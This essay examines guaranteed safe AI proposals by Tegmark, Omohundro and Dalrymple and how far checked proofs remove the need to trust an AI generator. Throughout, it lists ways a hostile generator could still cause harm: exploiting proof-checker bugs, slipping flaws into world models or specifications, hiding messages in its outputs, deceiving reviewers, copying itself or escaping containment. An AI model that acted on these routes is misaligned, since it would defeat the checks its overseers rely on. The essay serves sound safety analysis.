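# How proponents of guaranteed safe AI qualified the claim that the AI need not be trusted

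## What a checked proof does and does not establish

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for getting useful work out of powerful AI systems without relying on their good behaviour. Its proponents want a mathematical argument that an AI's product will stay within stated limits, checked by a simple program before anyone uses the product. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named the family and described its three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be fairly weak, such as an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm, but in the strongest case it is a proof.

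Under these proposals, an AI called the generator would write much of what is checked, including programs, plans, models and proofs. The generator may be a system that nobody understands or has reason to trust. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wrote that people could validate safety proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the AIs that generated them, where alignment is the match between an AI's aims and human ones. This is the no-trust claim, that a checked proof makes the trustworthiness of its author irrelevant. The claim is correct in one sense, and programmers have relied on it in that sense since the 1990s. It can also be read in two broader ways, neither of which follows from what a proof checker does.

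### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose a stranger reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Anyone who doubts this can redo the calculation, but checking is easier if the stranger also supplies the numbers 4 and −5. The doubter then only has to confirm that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18.

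The two extra numbers are a certificate, meaning data supplied with an answer that lets a simple checker confirm the answer is correct. The extended Euclidean algorithm, a standard method for finding common divisors, produces them as it runs. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses this algorithm as an example of a certifying algorithm, one that gives a certificate with every answer.

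Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019), in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, give the general form. Let x be the input, y the output and w the certificate. Write φ(x) for "x is a proper input", ψ(x, y) for "y is a correct output for x", and W(x, y, w) for the test that the checker applies. Someone has to prove, once,

φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) → ψ(x, y).

From then on, every answer that passes the test is correct. The author's motives don't matter because the formula has no term for where y and w came from. The values 4 and −5 are a good certificate even if a liar supplies them, and the test rejects 4 and −6 because the sum comes to −180.

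The idea came from a practical problem with LEDA, a software library that Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began in 1989. An early version of its planarity test, which decides whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines, gave wrong answers for some networks. Around 1995 the project rewrote its algorithms to be certifying. The new planarity test returned a crossing-free drawing with every yes and a sub-network that made such a drawing impossible with every no, so a user could check the answer without studying the program.

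*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does this with a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and rules. A complete checker can fit in about 350 lines of code.

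Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one because the checker looks at one step at a time and never has to choose the next. If an author has ten plausible moves at each of 50 steps, there are 10^50 sequences to search, while the checker inspects the 50 steps of just one. Real searches are better guided than this and real proofs are much longer, but the gap is still enormous. Hundreds of contributors spent years writing Mathlib, the main library of the widely used proof language Lean. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of Lean's newer checkers can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

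*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied the idea to programs from strangers, a situation close to the one the AI proposals describe. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends machine code with a proof attached. The recipient computes a logical formula from the code, whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy, and then checks that the proof proves this formula. Since the recipient computes the formula, the producer cannot substitute an easier one. Most tampering with the code or the proof makes the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy. The recipient has to trust only the checking program and the soundness of the policy.

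Those two items make up Necula's trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. One of Necula's case studies shows how much the policy matters. In it, a hand-written routine adds up a list of integers, and the policy requires the routine to read only permitted memory and to return an integer. The policy does not require that integer to be the right sum, so a routine that always returned zero would pass.

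### A tank with a proof

A very small control problem has all the parts. A tank overflows if its level goes above 10. At the start of a time step the level is x. During the step a controller pumps in an amount u, and an amount d flows out. The world model is

next level = x + u − d, with d ≥ 0.

The safety specification is that the level never exceeds 10. The generator proposes the controller u = min(1, 10 − x), which pumps in one unit, or whatever room is left if that is less. It also hands over a proof that a level of at most 10 stays at most 10:

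1. The smaller of two numbers is no larger than either of them, so u ≤ 10 − x.
2. Adding x to both sides gives x + u ≤ 10.
3. Since d ≥ 0, x + u − d ≤ x + u ≤ 10.

The next level is therefore at most 10, and so is every later level while the tank runs. The verifier is a proof checker that checks a three-line proof. It can do this without information about how or why the generator arrived at the controller.

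Now suppose half a unit of rain falls into the tank, which has no lid, while nobody draws any water. The level is 10, so the controller sets u = min(1, 0) = 0. The net outflow is d = −0.5, so the next level is 10 + 0 + 0.5 = 10.5, and the tank overflows.

The proof is still valid. A second checker would accept it too, because the theorem covers only cases in which d ≥ 0, and rain makes d negative. Someone who knows about the missing lid has to change the model to allow d = −0.5. Under the corrected model, no controller that can only add water can guarantee safety, because rain makes a full tank overflow even with the pump off. The generator would then fail to find a proof, and the engineers would learn from that failure that they need to fit a drain.

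Dalrymple and colleagues ask for world models that cover every effect relevant to the specification, and would rather include too many effects than too few. They also calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. In the tank example, if the chance of rain is one in a thousand at each step, the guaranteed probability of no overflow over a thousand steps falls to about 37 per cent. The true probability may be much higher, because rain won't necessarily make a half-empty tank overflow, but the proof no longer supports a higher figure.

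### Three meanings of "no need to trust the AI"

At its narrowest, a checked proof establishes that the theorem follows from its axioms. The AI that produced the proof need not be trusted on this point, provided the checker is sound. Dalrymple (2024) limits the claim to proofs in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, writing that black-box AI systems could do the hard work of searching for proofs "without compromising confidence that the proofs are correct".

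People may also mean that the verified product is safe in the real world. The rain example shows that this does not follow from the proof alone. The model and the specification must also fit the world, which no proof checker can establish. The generator's motives can also matter again if it helps to write the world model, as several of the proposals foresee. A generator that intended to cause a flood could write d ≥ 0, not mention the missing lid, and submit a flawless proof. For this reason, Dalrymple wants teams of humans to audit the models.

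The remaining meaning is that running the generator is safe, which a checked proof does not establish. Suppose the generator had a network connection during the hour it spent looking for its three-line proof, and used it to steal passwords or copy itself to another machine before submitting the proof. The checker would still be right to accept the proof, and in a dry climate the tank would still never overflow. But none of the theorem's variables, x, u and d, stands for what the AI did on its computer while searching. A theorem about water levels has no bearing on generator risk, which is the harm a generator could cause by what it does while working or by what it hides in its output.

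### Four routes to harm

A dangerous generator could still matter in four ways, even if nobody ever uses its output without a check.

1. A faulty checker. If a bug lets through the proof of a single false statement, a generator that finds the bug can "prove" anything, including that the controller u = 1 never overfills the tank. With a full tank and no outflow, that controller takes the level to 11.
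2. A wrong model or specification. Rain is an error in the model. The specification has a gap too: it sets no minimum level, so a controller that never pumps at all passes the check while the tank runs dry.
3. Hidden content in an accepted output. For any positive number c, the controller u = min(c, 10 − x) passes with the same three-line proof. The generator can therefore pick the digits of c to spell out a message, and how much it can send depends on how many such free choices the check leaves open.
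4. Actions taken outside the check. Whatever the generator does on its computer while searching, it does before the checker gives a verdict. Rejecting the proof afterwards undoes none of it.

### The trusted base in practice

Simple checkers can have bugs. LEDA's developers thought their checking programs were short enough to be obviously correct. One of them checks matchings, which are sets of links in a network in which no two share an endpoint. Abdulaziz and colleagues report that a later effort to formally verify this checker exposed a flaw. The program never tested whether the links in the proposed answer belonged to the network. In a network of four points a, b, c and d with a single link from a to b, the flawed checker would accept the claim that the largest matching has two links, a–b and an invented c–d. A correct matching program would never produce such an answer, which may be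 why nobody had noticed the flaw.

Builders of proof assistants, the programs in which people write formal proofs, long designed them with honest users in mind. Their usual safeguard is a small kernel that alone can certify theorems, so a bug in the surrounding tools leads at worst to a rejected proof. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) imagined a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it by tampering with how formulas appear on the screen. Paulson thought that guarding against this "smacks of paranoia". Lean's manual, the Lean Language Reference, now takes deliberate deception seriously. Its chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts from malicious ones and puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious class.

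On July 25, 2026, for example, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, written with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, but it was invalid. It exploited a missing check in how the kernel handled certain data types, as Lean's creator explains in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which every other statement follows, and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour. According to the release note, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the exploit worked even against the strictest checking procedure in the manual.

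The bogus proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, through an unrelated bug. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, since passing both took two separate bugs. That seems right, but an AI-assisted proof did pass both, and Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug.

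Engineers are probably closing the faulty-checker route fastest of the four. Since October 2026 Lean has shipped with four additional kernels, one of which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both that kernel and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The claim that the AI need not be trusted, in its narrow sense, therefore already applies to the checkers themselves. Relying on the new kernel still means assuming that set theory is consistent and trusting the compiler and runtime that turn the kernel into a working program.

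Errors in the statement are harder to eliminate through engineering. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives Fermat's Last Theorem as a reason for optimism. The proof is long and beyond most readers, but the theorem is short, and a human need only confirm that the Lean version of it expresses what was meant. People do not always make this check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains which tests a reader should run before relying on AI-written Lean code, and notes that in many cases nobody has yet run them systematically.

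Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating ordinary mathematical prose into Lean can change the meaning until the result compiles. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still proves its formal statement; the dispute is over how much it supports the English text. They also show that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Comparing "the tank never overflows" with a one-line formula is much easier, but a person doing so would still have to consider whether the formula accounts for rain.

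Verified software shows the same pattern. In the lean-zip project, ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an engineer's test of the program, in which another AI agent ran it more than 105 million times. The proofs held, and the agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a memory fault in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean program depends on. The other was a way to crash the part of the program that reads archive files, for which nobody had written any theorems.

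Checking a proof can itself be dangerous. A Lean proof usually arrives as a program that builds the proof, and the user has to run that program before the kernel can inspect the result. The Lean manual warns that such code can do anything when it runs, and that building files from a determined attacker can compromise the user's computer, which would make later checks unreliable. The manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, which limits what the code can access, and exports the result as plain data. It then runs that data through the kernel outside the sandbox and confirms that the theorem proved is the one the user asked for.

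The manual then lists what the user must still take on trust, including the kernel, the wording of the theorem, and the safety of the sandbox. So containment, meaning limits on what a generator or its output can reach or communicate, is part of the trusted base even for pure mathematics. This sandbox holds only the submitted file, not the AI that wrote it, which ran earlier on another machine under whatever limits its operator had set.

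## The 2023 claim that proofs remove the need to trust the AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research published *Provably Safe Systems* in September 2023 as a plan for surviving AI that is hostile and smarter than people. They extended the idea of Necula's proof-carrying code, which protected a computer from a stranger's program, to chips, drones and laboratories. They expected every artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human or better abilities in every area, to hack systems and break codes as well as the best human hackers. Their safeguards therefore had to hold against an AI that was trying to defeat them.

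### How proofs would restrain a hostile AI

The plan divides making a safe program into four jobs: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI would do most of the work. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, with help from AGI, and they forbid AI from writing the proof checker. People would need to understand only the specification and a checker of a few hundred lines, not the code or the proof.

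The finished programs would generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which look too messy to prove much about. A language model could write the code directly, or a second AI could extract the algorithm that a trained network had learned. In *Provably Safe AI*, a December 2023 talk, Tegmark (2023) described a toy example of extraction. Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool turned what it had learned into a Python program. They then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those used in training. Nobody has to trust the network's arithmetic after that, because the Python program does the adding. Tegmark (2025), also called *Provably Safe AI*, still argued for verified code in place of neural networks.

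Put in order, the argument for control runs as follows.

1. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible.
2. Proofs are hard to find and cheap to check, so people can use proofs that they don't understand from AIs that they don't trust.
3. An AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world.
4. Harmful actions need equipment, such as computer chips, DNA synthesis machines, drones or missile launchers. (Tegmark and Omohundro leave this step implicit.)
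5. Engineers can build such equipment so that it acts only after checking a proof that the program or action meets a specification.
6. Even a hostile superintelligence then can't cause the harms that the specifications rule out.

Much depends on what Tegmark and Omohundro call "provably compliant hardware", meaning devices that provably meet a formal specification. A graphics chip of this kind would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance. A drone or a DNA machine would contain secure hardware that checks a proof or a cryptographic signature before each sensitive action, an arrangement they call a provable contract. They write that these limits would work like laws of physics for software.

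Suppose terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it by drone. Under the plan, any one of four checks would stop the attack: the data centre's chips would not run an uncertified AI, the design program would not release a design without a safety proof, the DNA machine would not start, and the drones would not take off.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may find that way. But a missing proof shows only that some situation compatible with the axioms breaks the property, and that situation may never arise. In the tank example, an engineer who lets d take any value can't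 prove that the tank never overflows, because the axioms then allow rain, yet a tank in a desert may never overflow. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. Peter McCluskey, who summarised the paper in Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023), doubted that searches for a proof would be exhaustive enough for a failure to mean much.

That part of the paper is about whether safety requires proofs. The no-trust claim is about whether proofs are enough.

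### "We don't depend on trustable AIs!"

McCluskey's summary, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Provably Safe AI*, gave the plan's first step as writing trustworthy AIs that could search for proofs and verify them. Omohundro objected in the discussion of the post: "We don't depend on trustable AIs!" Anybody can create a proof, Omohundro explained, and others can check it without trusting its creator. Omohundro gave the example of Metamath, an especially simple system for formal proofs. Someone had written a 350-line Python program that could check all 40,000 Metamath theorems in a few seconds. Omohundro conceded that this small program has to be correct, but wrote that beyond it there was no need to trust any AI.

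As a statement about the validity of proofs this is right, and a person can read 350 lines in an afternoon.

Omohundro then made a stronger claim, that untrusted AIs could supply designs and software with proofs attached, which people could check and then use "without concern for the properties of the AI which generated them". A correct checker is not enough to support this claim about the products, because the AI's properties still matter wherever the specification leaves a choice open. A hostile AI might look for such a gap and submit the tank controller that never pumps, which an honest AI would be unlikely to do.

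Omohundro knew long before 2023 that proofs depend on models. Slides from Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) include the warning that "proofs are only as good as the accuracy of the model". A forum post on a Tegmark talk, *Thoughts on Max Tegmark’s AI verification*, describes a program that comes with a proof that it will always switch itself off within a day. When someone runs it, it stays on because it has rewritten itself into a different program, perhaps through a Linux bug that was missing from the proof's model.

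The 2023 paper lists many more things that must be right than the forum comment does. Humans have to understand the specification. The hardware that checks the proofs has to resist tampering, and Tegmark and Omohundro list a formal account of tamper detection among the unsolved problems. Sensors have to be trustworthy too, since an attacker might alter the picture from a single camera. The paper also cites an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip. Each use of a rare instruction charges the capacitor a little, until it opens a back door. Tegmark and Omohundro would prevent this with provably protected manufacturing, which requires further proofs about additional equipment.

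Tegmark and Omohundro assert in very strong terms that the product would be safe, but only if engineering that did not exist could be developed. McCluskey noticed a tension between their language of mathematical certainty and their discussion of sensors, where they hope to increase reliability but offer no full guarantee.

### Who writes the specification?

One respondent to Omohundro accepted that nobody needs to trust an AI that works to a specification the checker understands, but expected the need for AI to arise in "generating the right specifications".

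Another commenter in the thread described a system with two AIs. People write a sentence saying that no one can fly this plane into a building, and the first AI turns it into a formal specification. The second AI writes the flight software and a proof that the software meets the specification. The software goes into the plane only after a simple checker confirms the proof. The commenter agreed that the second AI therefore doesn't have to be safe, but argued that the whole safety problem remains with the first. Its specification might be mathematics as hard to understand as a neural network, in which case nobody could confirm that it captures the original requirement. If the first AI were trying to cause a crash, it could define "building" to exclude one tower. The second AI could then honestly produce a valid proof for software that allows the plane to hit that tower.

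The commenter was partly unfair to treat a citation on autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal mathematics, as the paper's only suggestion for how to write specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro say they want humans to keep the job of writing them. But they also want AGI to help ensure that the specification covers every desirable property, and an untrustworthy AGI could fail to mention one. The objection is weaker if people write the specification and an AI only comments on it, but it applies fully if the specification grows too complex for people to read.

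Specifying some everyday concepts might itself require trusting a neural network. A third commenter asked for a mathematical function that takes the colour values of a 1,024-by-1,024 image and gives the probability that the image shows a dog. The best method available is to train a neural network on pictures of dogs and use the function it computes. That function would fill thousands of pages if written out. Anyone who used it as a specification would be trusting a neural network again, and "virus", "terrorist" and "help" are harder to define than "dog".

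Omohundro answered that coarse guardrails have fairly simple specifications, which people can reuse in many settings. For example, all software should come with proofs that it never reads or writes outside its permitted memory and never exposes private information. Robots, cars and planes should not crash into things or harm people. Omohundro thought these coarse constraints would be enough to prevent existential disasters, with finer ones to follow. The first guardrails would probably be digital versions of rules that people already follow, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rules for biohazard laboratories. Omohundro agreed that choosing the rules was "not at all trivial" and wanted it to be one of humanity's main activities for the next decade.

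This answers part of the objection. The rule about memory is short enough for a person to read, and Necula enforced something like it in the 1990s. Other items on the list are harder than they look. Before anyone can prove that a program keeps private information private, someone has to mark which information is private. A proof that a robot never harms people needs a definition of harm and some way for the robot to recognise a person, which is the same problem as in the dog example. Software that handles memory perfectly can still fly a plane into a building. Omohundro continued to answer critics of the plan in 2024 and 2025, but in this thread the case for specifying safety without trusted AI rests on the hope that the simple rules are also the most important ones.

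McCluskey, who was mostly sympathetic, accepted human-written specifications for AIs near the human level. McCluskey expected that soon after that stage, people would need something closer to an AI-written account of what humanity wants.

### Running the generator

Omohundro's earlier plans also required proofs about the AI that does the design work. The roadmap in the 2011 slides starts with limited systems that people can prove safe on ordinary hardware. Those systems help design better hardware and less constrained successors, with stronger guarantees at each stage. *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (Omohundro, 2014) calls its version the "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy". Tegmark and Omohundro cite that work as a source of their approach, but in their 2023 plan the AI that writes the proofs can be a black box that nobody has proved anything about.

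Tegmark and Omohundro never state outright that running such a generator is safe. Their premise is that computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions. If every dangerous machine already had its lock, a hostile generator could do much less damage, whatever it computed. But the locks don't exist yet, and Tegmark and Omohundro write that people need AI to build them rapidly and at scale, so the generator would have to start work before the protection against it was in place. A narrow theorem prover might do the early work with little risk, and the provers they cite from 2020 and 2022 were narrow, but they do not limit the generator to such systems.

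Locks on machines also don't cover the people who read the generator's output. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that an AGI could probably persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and they give this as a reason not to leave nuclear weapons in the hands of small groups. They don't apply the warning to the staff who would run the generator.

One passage comes close to discussing generator risk. An AI may need to be at least an AGI before it can write out its own black-box knowledge as code. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge the worry that their method would then work only after someone had built AGI, which some researchers think would be too late. As an alternative, they propose having another AI extract the knowledge from the first one's network. The first AI may then be less capable, but people would still have to train it and run the second one.

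Tegmark's December talk also leaves this gap unaddressed. He imagined a listener asking how anyone could trust "this AI and its tool and its proof" when all of them are too long to comprehend. He answered that proofs are easy to check and that the Metamath checker is short. This is a reason to trust the proof, and to trust the tool to the extent that the specification covers it, but not a reason to trust the AI while it is running.

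In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest general uses of provable hardware that could also help to contain a generator. Chips could stop working without a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which would let a regulator shut down any AI running on those chips. Other hardware could work only in permitted places, or give each program access only to what it needs. They do not discuss isolating the AI that writes the proofs, or limiting what it can send to the people and machines around it.

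Within a month of the paper's publication, McCluskey asked how new neural networks could be trained under a rule that powerful chips run only provably safe software. Training a network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it, possibly while it is already very intelligent. McCluskey suggested that the proof might have to be about the training software. For an arbitrarily capable network, it might have to show that no information about the network could leave the training run except through the process that checks its safety. The proof would then be about the container rather than the AI inside. McCluskey did not know how to build such a container, but would not bet that it was beyond "GPT-7". Omohundro did not address the question in the thread.

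## Where ARIA's first programme thesis placed trust, 2024

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund ambitious research, soon committed £59 million over four years to a version of this idea, in a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer better known as davidad, who had worked at Oxford and Protocol Labs. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), Dalrymple said that scientific world models and mathematical proofs could give AI systems the kind of safety assurances that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

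Dalrymple published the plan as a programme thesis in February 2024 and revised it twice that year, as versions 1.1 and 1.2. Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro, he set a limit on the capability of any AI that helps write the specification.

### From frontier model to deployed system

The workflow begins with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of the day. Engineers copy it and train the copies for different jobs. Dalrymple shows the steps in a diagram in version 1.1:

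1. Some copies help people describe the world and decide what would count as unsafe. One discusses risks and benefits with the public, another talks with trusted scientists, and others read papers and data. Each proposes changes, called patches, to a shared mathematical model and specification.
2. People audit and review every patch.
3. Another copy goes through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and becomes the controller for a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid. The training favours controllers that are easy to verify.
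4. A further copy searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and writes the proof out as a certificate.
5. A formally verified proof checker examines the certificate. If the certificate passes, the controller is ready to deploy.

Dalrymple calls this arrangement a gatekeeper. In the diagram, the gate comes before deployment. Version 1.1 also provides for a "sociotechnical gate", where diverse groups of stakeholders, rather than the checker, make the final decision on whether each deployment goes ahead.

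If the checker rejects a certificate, the software returns an error message or an example of a situation where the controller fails, and the AI tries again. A hostile AI could use these repeated attempts to look for a bug in the checker, which makes a verified checker more valuable.

The resulting controller would still be a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro generally wanted to replace networks with ordinary code, but Dalrymple wanted to retrain, prune or compress the frontier model into a network that a proof could cover, even if no person could read it. Operators would then depend heavily on the proof, because nobody could inspect the network for problems the proof didn't cover. The proof would also apply to the network as a mathematical function, not to the program that operators run. Dalrymple hoped for a tool that would turn the network into a program with high assurance that it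 computes exactly the verified function, but listed this only as a stretch goal.

### Why people have to check the models

In the diagram, Dalrymple limits the AI copies that help write models and specifications to "roughly human-level", while the AI that trains controllers and searches for proofs is "potentially strongly superhuman".

A checker can test any proposed proof that a controller meets the specification but, as in the rain example, it can't test whether the model fits the world. An engineer could write a formal test of whether a model of an electricity grid is good, but somebody would then have to ask whether that test matched the grid. At some point people have to compare the mathematics with what they know about the world. Dalrymple describes the models they have audited as a "root of trust" for the certification.

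Those people are at a disadvantage if the author is much smarter than they are. The diagram includes no reason for the human-level limit, but Dalrymple had come close to giving one in the discussion of *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (davidad, 2023). A commenter asked how anyone could tell whether an AI's argument was persuading people of something wrong. Dalrymple replied that a superintelligence could make only one kind of argument, that its proposed controller satisfies the specification. Arguments about what the specification should contain would take place earlier, with AI assistants "that are not smarter-than-human".

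He also explained in the list why he thought people might be able to audit the model and the specification, even though he expected a superintelligence's plans to be far too complex for them to check. Scientific principles and requirements are generally much simpler than engineering blueprints.

This is a better answer than Omohundro gave to the question of who writes the specification, although the limit only reduces the danger. People deceive auditors, so a human-level AI could too. In version 1.1, the assistants' jobs include data cleaning, which means proposing patches that make measurements consistent and plausible. Suppose the records for the tank include one night when the level rose with the pump off because of rain. An assistant might propose deleting that reading as a sensor fault, either by honest mistake or with hostile intent, and the reviewer couldn't tell which from the patch.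 If the reviewer accepts it, the model will leave out the rain. The assistants also all descend from the same frontier model, so several might make, or conceal, the same error.

Besides the audit, Dalrymple wanted tools for studying sample runs of a proposed controller, trying to break it, and adding safety requirements that people had forgotten. During operation, other software would compare incoming data with the model and flag any disagreement. If a tank's level rose with the pump off, the mismatch would show that d can be negative, perhaps in time for someone to act.

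### A bound on the probability of harm

Even a flawless proof in this workflow would not show that harm is impossible. It would show that harm is unlikely according to the model:

for every C in I, P(events turn out unsafe, starting from C) ≤ p.

Here C is a possible starting situation, I is the family of all plausible ones, and p is the risk people have agreed to accept. Developers commonly test a model on a finite list of questions, but a user may later ask something not on the list. Dalrymple wanted a statement about every situation in I, which can be infinite.

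The formula handles two kinds of ignorance. If rainfall records exist, the model can give rain a probability. If nobody knows whether the next owner will fit a lid, the model can include both cases without assigning them probabilities, and the bound has to hold in each.

Dalrymple gives an example of a specification that, in words, requires

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control, but would not have if the AI had done nothing) < 10^−4.

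Both halves refer to the same unknowns, such as weather and equipment failures. Suppose a model of an electricity grid has 100,000 equally likely scenarios. In 300 of them, a storm injures the same people whatever the AI does, so those scenarios do not count. In nine others, the AI's actions injure someone who would otherwise have been fine. The probability is 9 in 100,000, just under the limit, so the controller passes.

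It would pass whether each of those nine scenarios injured one person or a thousand, because the formula depends only on whether anyone is harmed. The formula also ignores injuries that the AI prevents and doesn't specify a time period. If the limit applied to each day separately, the risk over a year could reach about 3.6 per cent. A proof checker would not flag any of this, so the people who approve the specification have to notice it.

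A short certificate can establish a bound like this without any simulation. Among the candidates, Dalrymple lists a kind of supermartingale, which is a score whose average never rises from one step to the next. Take a simplified case in which a tank starts at level 6. At each step the level rises by one with probability 1/11 and falls by one with probability 10/11. The process stops at level 0 or level 10, and level 10 counts as unsafe. The generator supplies the score

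V(x) = 10^(x − 10),

which is never negative. It equals 10^−4 at the start and 1 at level 10. The average score after one more step is

(1/11) × 10V(x) + (10/11) × V(x)/10 = V(x),

so the average never rises above 10^−4. If the chance of reaching level 10 were greater than 10^−4, the average would have to rise above 10^−4 too, because the score at level 10 is 1. The checker therefore needs only a few lines of arithmetic, although finding a suitable score for a real electricity grid could be extremely hard.

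### Switching to a backup

A proof that covers every situation in advance may not be feasible, so version 1.1 also includes a design in which the gatekeeper checks each action while the system is running. The design has a main controller, built for good performance, and a backup controller, built only to be verifiably safe. Before each action, a fast verifier must certify that the backup would very likely still be able to return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier cannot certify this, or runs out of time, the backup takes over.

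Suppose the tank has a drain that removes two units per step, and that rain adds at most half a unit. The backup turns off the pump and opens the drain. At level 8, the main controller issues a command to pump in one unit. The level could then reach 9.5, but the backup could still lower it from there, so the pump runs. At 9.5, the main controller issues a command to pump in another unit. That could take the level to 11, so the verifier blocks the command, and the backup brings the level down to 8 or less.

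The backup can always recover when it takes over, because the system took its last action only after the verifier had confirmed that the backup could recover from the result. This is a proof by induction, as long as the backup can also recover from the starting state. The argument holds even if the main controller is a black box or hostile. But "very likely" leaves a small risk at each step, and these risks add up. The design also needs a safe state to retreat to, which could mean draining a tank or, for an aircraft, having a backup that can land it.

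These protections apply to the controller that people deploy, not to the AI that searches for proofs in the laboratory.

### Security against leaks

Dalrymple required a secure environment for the programme's machine-learning work. He asked for serious measures, such as strict non-disclosure agreements and policies on devices, to prevent leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and even of most concrete algorithmic ideas. He explained that the results must not spread irreversibly because success "would substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents. A method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also work for someone with a harmful specification. ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024), which sought an organisation to do the work, kept the requirement and again described it as protection against leaks.

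Measures that stop people from taking the technology out only partly confine a hostile model. A computer with no outside connection makes it harder for a thief to copy the weights and for the model to copy itself. But non-disclosure agreements and phone bans would not stop a model from persuading an operator, or from hiding a message in a controller that the laboratory later releases on purpose. Version 1.1 has no measures aimed at these dangers.

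In an August 2023 list, Dalrymple proposed to "keep superintelligent capabilities in a box" and to take out only plans for bounded tasks that verifiably meet safety criteria. He warned that an unsafe superintelligence might work out its situation and try to escape by hiding information in its output or by tricking staff with targeted messages. To prevent this, he proposed a formally verified computing environment, finished before anyone trains a model large enough to cause a serious accident. He also wanted limits on the complexity of the plans, strict control of physical access, and automatic erasure if intruders broke into the data centre. He thought these measures were roughly sufficient. If the AI could not prove a tight enough bound for a controller, the controller would stay in the box, and the failure would be "a flop rather than a foom", where a foom is a runaway growth in an AI's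 power.

The list appeared shortly before Tegmark and Omohundro published their paper, so at least one proponent planned to use both proofs and a box from the beginning, rather than adding the box later to answer critics. At the time, Dalrymple called the plan the Open Agency Architecture. In March 2024 he added a note to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* saying that the ARIA thesis had made that early draft largely outdated. The note led readers to version 1.1 of the thesis, which included the human audits and the proof checker but not the box.

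Dalrymple gives no reason for leaving out containment. He may have thought that a four-year programme to demonstrate one controller in a narrow field would not need to confine anything superhuman. But his diagram allows for a strongly superhuman generator, and he presents the workflow as a route to safe transformative AI. A later summary in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, which describes his approach as treating unsafe AI "kind of like uranium" inside a containment vessel, fits the 2023 list better than the 2024 thesis.

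### Version 1.2 and the search for a machine-learning team

Version 1.2 of the thesis, from August 2024 (its header still has "v1.1"), mainly changed what it said about the guarantee. The subtitle went from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "Constructing safety by design". Dalrymple now called it uncertain whether black-box AI could feasibly supply the proofs, and wanted to explore weaker kinds of certificate in parallel.

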